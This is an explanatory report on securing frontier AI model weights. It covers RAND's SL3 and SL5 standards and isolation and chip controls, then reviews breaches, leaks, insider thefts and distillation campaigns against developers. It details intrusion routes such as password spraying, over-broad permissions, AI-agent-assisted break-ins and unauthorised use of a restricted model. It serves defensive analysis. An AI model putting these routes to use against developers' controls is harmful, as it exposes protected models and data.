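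Authorised code could also leak the weights by combining several operations that are each permitted. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. Chips could check the whole sequence of operations, or developers could use larger blocks of code that have been verified in advance. Developers could adopt the second solution without waiting for chip makers, but it might make their software more complicated.

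Security features built into chips would probably slow research less than isolation would, because researchers can keep working through the network. The larger obstacle is lead time, since a developer that wants new features has to persuade a chip maker to add them while the chip is still in design, years before delivery.

### Network isolation

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so an attacker abroad cannot log in to it, scan it for flaws or copy the weights out through it.

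The SL5 draft adds a second boundary inside the isolated network. It would keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Training, fine-tuning and any research that needs direct access to the weights would happen there, using only code that had passed tests and been digitally signed. Other experiments could run outside the enclaves under looser rules.

The buildings would follow the rules for rooms that hold US intelligence secrets. They would normally have no windows, all equipment would be wired, and shielding would block radio signals. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

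Attackers have reached even isolated networks, for instance through infected portable drives, which RAND lists as one of its 38 attack routes. Insiders and tampered hardware also remain risks. Training data has to come from outside the network and may contain hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want people and software to screen it first, but admit that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

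The draft's ban on interactive coding inside an enclave would change research more than any other control. A researcher could not type a command, look at the result and try another. Each new piece of code would first need to be tested and signed.

Complete isolation also rules out serving customers over the internet. RAND made an exception for copies in production use, and the SL5 draft covers research, training and internal use. A developer could therefore keep its newest model on an isolated network while running an older one online. Thiergart and colleagues expect this arrangement to become more attractive as models begin to automate AI research, because a model would then be worth more inside the company than as a product.

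### Combining the controls

Since every control leaves some routes open, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 20 percent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 4 percent with two layers and 0.16 percent with four.

That calculation assumes the layers fail independently, which is hard to achieve. Two monitoring systems on the same operating system share its flaws, and one administrator may be able to switch off both. RAND adds that a state with 50 zero-days can defeat layers that would stop an attacker with two.

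### The SL3 and SL5 standards

Two documents from 2026 come closer to a formal standard than RAND's 2024 lists do. Both adapt NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls against theft by organised crime and insiders. The controls address 31 theft routes that RAND considers highly feasible, and a developer should be able to introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

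The SL5 draft comes from a non-profit task force that started work in March 2025. The task force has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, the US think tank involved in the project. Security staff from frontier developers took part, and the draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. Their contributions do not commit either company to the standard.

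| | SL3 set | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Published | August 2026 | March 2026, updated in June |
| Status | Proposed framework | Version 0.1 |
| Attackers | Organised crime and insiders | The most capable states |
| Controls | 262 | 43, in 10 families |
| Coverage | Protection of weights at SL3 | Only measures that take years to prepare |
| Timetable | Six to 12 months | Ready by 2028 or 2029 |

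The web edition of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists fewer controls than the 262 for SL3, but the two counts are not comparable because the SL5 draft covers only facilities, hardware, staff and other matters that a developer has to plan years ahead. A complete SL5 standard would add most of the controls from existing government rules for high-security systems.

The documents are useful to auditors as well as security teams. In 2024, an auditor deciding whether a company met SL3 had only a short list of suggested measures and a definition based on the attackers the company should be able to stop. With 262 separate controls, the auditor can record which ones are missing. Meeting all of them would still not prove that the company could stop a crime syndicate, because only expert judgement links the controls to that outcome.

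### RAND's one-year claim and the position in 2026

In May 2024, RAND named seven measures that developers should prioritise: centralised copies of the weights, fewer people with authorised access, hardened interfaces, third-party attack tests, several layers of defence, insider-threat programmes and confidential computing. It said none was widely implemented but all were feasible within a year.

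The leading developers have probably introduced most of these seven measures since then. All except confidential computing appear in RAND's lists for SL2 or SL3, so if OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, they must have had many of the others. Public statements also suggest this, but they describe only some of the measures, and outsiders have not checked them.

There is less evidence about other developers, and it is less encouraging. Thiergart thought in 2025 that some were well below the leaders in security, and several have published nothing specific about their controls. *AI Security Priorities* says the global AI field has yet to adopt systematic security practices, but that field includes governments and ordinary companies, so the claim is not specifically about frontier developers.

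RAND estimated what developers could do, so their slow response does not prove the estimate wrong. The estimate does look too optimistic for confidential computing, at least in a form strong enough to stop states. For the other six, cost, lost research time and competing priorities are more likely to explain the delay than technical impossibility. RAND's new estimate of six to 12 months for SL3 may also prove optimistic if developers do not prioritize the work.

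### Whether SL5 is attainable

Some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, which can recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery and use flaws that nobody else has found. Other experts thought that RAND's SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. This disagreement suggests that people outside intelligence agencies can know little about the subject.

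RAND thought in 2024 that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states. The SL5 draft also depends on three assumptions that it treats as uncertain: that private vetting is good enough, that software can detect hidden attacks in training data, and that long-distance links between sites can be made safe.

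A developer that could afford the tens of billions of dollars Nevo estimates might still fall behind its competitors. Its researchers would have to wait for their code to be signed, and it might be unable to train one model across several data centres.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) disputes the claim that SL5 is unattainable. It describes a data centre that runs trained models and could be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

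This answers only part of the objection. Such centres would run fixed software, limit connections and admit few people, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would protect a finished model, but researchers could not use them to train the next one, and a thief might steal the weights from the training cluster before they reached the secure building.

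Nevo responds to the concern about cost by saying that the country can prepare for SL5 without adopting it immediately. Government and industry would develop the tools, test them in small pilot facilities and apply them only to models that turned out to need them. He argues that this preparation does not itself slow AI progress. The SL5 task force similarly aims to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

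The argument is convincing for standards, prototypes and chip features, which cost little compared with full-scale facilities. It is weaker for buildings and specialised hardware, because developers or taxpayers have to pay for them years in advance, whether or not anyone uses them. Waiting is also risky, because a state could steal the weights during the six months of preparation, or place an agent or a tampered component inside the company before the stricter rules began.

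Pursuing SL5 might be worth some of the expense even if a developer never reaches it. According to RAND, even the most capable states rarely mount the kind of operation SL5 is meant to stop, because it requires so many specialists and so much money. A developer whose weights a state could steal only through such an operation would be much safer than one that an ordinary state-backed group could break into.

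## Breaches, leaks and insider thefts on record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Several intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic became public in 2026, but neither the companies nor prosecutors have said that anyone copied weights.

The nearest cases are two leaks by people outside the developer, several thefts of other information, and one group's unauthorised use of an unreleased model.

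### Why an empty record is weak evidence

A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer can keep serving customers as before. The developer will learn of the theft only if it catches the copying or the stolen model turns up somewhere. Even then, it may not disclose the theft, and California's reporting duty would not cover a theft that hurt nobody.

In early 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI did not announce the intrusion, and the public learned of it when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. It has not explained how the hacker got in.

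The lack of reported thefts proves little if few thefts become public. If the public heard about one theft in ten, the chance that none of seven thefts had become public would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. If the public heard about half, that chance would be under 1 percent. Nobody knows the true share, and it probably depends on the thief. A criminal who published or sold stolen weights would likely expose the theft, while an intelligence service would try to hide it. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states.

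### Leaks and access through partners

Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted them for download through the online forum 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

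Meta and Mistral had already given copies of these files to outsiders, so nobody had to break into either company to get them, and MFA on the developers' own systems would not have prevented the leaks. Whether the leaks count as thefts depends on the definition, but they are the clearest public examples of weights reaching people who were not supposed to have them. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model was watermarked, which can help a developer trace a leak but does not prevent one.

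The best-known case of 2026 also involved a partner's access. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, and limited access to about 40 organisations. Members of a private Discord channel were using it the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had a working login. The group combined that login with details from a data leak at Mercor, a start-up that works with AI companies, and guessed where Anthropic hosted the model.

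The group told Bloomberg it had built simple websites with Mythos and had not used it for hacking. It also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

Accounts of Anthropic's reply differ. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* reports that the company had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos. The Decoder reports a narrower claim, that nothing suggested the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos breached! Unauthorised access raises security concerns* reports that the group gave Bloomberg proof that it was using the model regularly, which makes the narrower claim easier to believe.

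The group could send requests to Mythos, but nobody has reported that it copied the weights, and Anthropic could end the access by closing an account. MFA might not have kept the group out, since a contractor with a valid login can normally supply the second factor too. The more likely gap is in least privilege, because a login issued for contract work apparently also gave access to a model that Anthropic had meant for a few dozen organisations.

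Attackers can also get in through suppliers' software. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that it had broken into Anthropic through flaws in third-party business software. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success before its AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages.

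Cathedral said the Slack channels included discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the breach was limited to some sales, human resources and IT systems, and that Cathedral had not accessed source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Each company has an interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells hacking and defence services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

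### Missing MFA and excessive permissions

Microsoft (2024) confirmed that the intrusion into its corporate email began with an account that lacked MFA. It attributed the attack to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers used a *password spray*, trying a few common passwords on many accounts. To avoid detection, they chose a limited number of accounts, made few attempts on each and sent their traffic through home internet connections. They eventually guessed the password of an old test account and got in because the account did not have MFA.

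The attackers used a test account to take over an old test application that had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones a role that could read mailboxes. They then took emails and attached documents from senior leaders and from staff in departments such as cybersecurity and legal. According to Microsoft's first notice, quoted in *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (Schneier, 2024), the attackers were initially looking for information about themselves.

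Schneier, a security expert, asked why the test account could reach executives' email and why it had no second factor. A second factor would probably have stopped this attack at the login. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage however the attacker got in.

The intrusion began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. Earlier in 2023, Microsoft researchers had published their estimate of how well MFA works, but the company had not applied MFA to every account.

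No AI law required MFA on that account. Microsoft had signed the White House commitments four months before the attack, but its security promise concerned unreleased weights, and nothing suggests that the attackers took any. Microsoft's own rules may have applied. IT Brew's *Microsoft’s latest compromise may have been easily avoidable* (2024) quoted Alex Stamos, an executive at the rival security company SentinelOne, as saying that Microsoft "was not enforcing their own policies on certain systems". Microsoft said only that mandatory policy would ensure MFA if a team set up the same account today, which leaves open whether the policy already covered old accounts in 2023.

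A test of OpenAI's defences also revealed excessive permissions. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts with help from Anthropic's Claude models. A coding tool connected to one of those accounts gave them access to OpenAI's main internal code repository. They got there in less than 72 hours, proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code, according to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*.

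OpenAI says that the repository does not contain model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. But five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Employees had complained about this for years, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Their account supports the view that developers avoid controls that slow research, although it comes from unnamed people with a grievance.

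In August 2026, the OpenAI executive in charge of product development moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The move followed the Hacktron test and an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, and it came in the same month that the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. Any of these could have prompted it.

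### Exposed credentials at AI companies

Attackers can use credentials that companies publish by accident. In 2025, the security company Wiz searched GitHub for leaked credentials belonging to the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent privately held AI companies that includes Anthropic. Wiz's *Exposure Report* found that 65 percent of the companies with a GitHub presence, or about 30, had leaked at least one verified secret, such as a key or token that lets a program log in to a service.

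Wiz searched further than an ordinary scan would, covering old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal projects as well as the companies' official pages. One company had leaked a secret even though it had no public code repositories of its own. Wiz found no leaks at about a third of the AI companies with a large enough presence on GitHub, including one with 60 public repositories, although it had expected to find leaks at all of them.

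Wiz found that an unnamed company had leaked a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz does not report whether anyone else found the token or downloaded anything. MFA for staff would not protect models that a leaked token can open. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to reach them or got no reply.

The 65 percent figure is not an estimate of how many frontier developers have exposed their weights. The list leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft and includes many companies that do not train frontier models. A company also counted as affected if it had leaked a single secret, whether that secret gave access to stored models or to a minor service.

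Wiz has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells a product that finds leaked secrets. Sukonik and Ghalleb (2025) advertise the product in *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed*. The scan would be more persuasive if an outsider had repeated it, but Wiz has not named most of the companies.

### Insiders at Google and OpenAI

The most thoroughly documented theft of AI secrets was by an insider who did no hacking. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to help develop software for its AI data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential files. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 of them to personal accounts while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026.

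The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run large models, including the system that assigns work to its chips, according to a Justice Department statement reprinted in Silicon Valley Daily's *Google Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024). Nobody has reported that the files included model weights. When prosecutors first charged Ding, they did not allege that he had passed specific stolen data to either Chinese company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024).

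Ding began uploading files in May 2022, but Google did not notice until December 2023, about 19 months later, according to CBS News' *U.S. charges Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. A transfer he made while in China exposed him. He had worked there for months during the thefts, and a colleague regularly scanned his badge at a Google building to make him appear present, according to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*.

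MFA would not have stopped Ding, who was entitled to log in. Monitoring might have caught him much earlier, but 500 documents are easy to overlook in a large company's traffic. A terabyte of weights would be far more conspicuous, so Google's failure to spot the documents does not prove it would have missed the theft of a model. The favour with the badge also suggests that colleagues may undermine controls that rely on them, such as two-person authorisation.

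A suspected insider at OpenAI seems to have been trying to record conversations. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believes it had been there for about two days. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. He was not authorized to enter the room, which had no camera when the recorder was planted, according to KSAT's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

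Prosecutors also allege that the engineer used an employee AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to a court filing described by Reuters. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* points out that the allegations are unproven and that the authorities have not publicly established that a foreign government was involved.

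OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, he was collecting know-how that a stolen model does not include, and controls on the weight files would not have protected that knowledge.

Ding also received a job offer from abroad within weeks of his first uploads, and he did not tell Google about either of his Chinese affiliations, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. An insider-threat programme can look for undeclared outside work. But many AI engineers receive job offers from abroad, so an offer alone is weak evidence that someone might steal.

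### The cases compared

| Case | What was taken or reached | Way in | Control missing or bypassed | Did a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineer, 2022–23 | Over 500 files on AI data centres | His own authorised access | Monitoring of uploads; badge checks | No AI rule |
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Details about GPT-4 | Not public | Not public | No AI rule |
| Llama, 2023 | Weights | Copies shared with researchers | Protection against copying by recipients | No; Meta relied on licence terms |
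| Microsoft email, 2023–24 | Emails and attached documents | Guessed password on an old test account | MFA; least privilege | No AI rule; possibly company policy |
| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Customer's employee | Protection against copying by recipients | No AI rule |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of an unreleased model | Contractor's login and a guessed location | Probably least privilege | Unclear; the EU duty names no control |
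| OpenAI code, July 2026 | Access to internal code, which the testers did not read | Software flaws, then employees' accounts | Limits on connected tools | EU duty in force but not yet enforceable; names no control |
| OpenAI recorder, September 2026 | Possibly confidential conversations | Employee in a room he could not enter (alleged) | Room access; camera | No AI rule on meeting rooms |
| Anthropic business systems, October 2026 | Staff, sales and IT data | Flaws in suppliers' software | Security of third-party software | EU duty covers models, not office systems as such |

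The EU entry for Mythos is unclear because Anthropic had restricted the preview to selected organisations, so the model may not yet have counted as being on the European market.

None of the AI laws in force at the time specified the control that failed, so these cases cannot show whether developers comply better with a legal requirement than with a voluntary commitment. Requiring MFA for staff who can read the weights is useful, but it would have left several of these routes open.

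These nine cases also can't be used to calculate rates. To estimate how much a lack of MFA raises the risk of a breach, a researcher would need to know how many accounts without MFA were never breached and how often attackers tried. Nobody has published those figures for AI developers. Wiz could report a percentage because it started from a fixed list of companies and checked those with a GitHub presence, whether or not they had leaks.

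The mix of cases also depends on what becomes public. US authorities can arrest an employee in California, but a hacker working for a foreign state may never appear in court. Security researchers publicise their own successful break-ins, and journalists pay more attention to OpenAI and Anthropic than to smaller developers. Two of the nine cases involve suspected or convicted insiders, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of all incidents that insiders cause.

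### Copying a model's behaviour

Some of the largest reported campaigns against AI developers did not involve access to weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for distillation. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

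OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee that month, saying that Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get around its access restrictions. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based companies had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

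The developers have a commercial interest in these accusations, and Computer Weekly notes that they have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission. The agencies' warning makes the claims more credible. But even if the claims are entirely correct, the Chinese companies obtained answers that the models were built to give and still had to train their own models, whereas a thief with the weights would have had the original model.

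The defences differ as well. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy customer could easily reach that number, so a limit on each account would not necessarily stop such a campaign. A developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts belong to the same operation.
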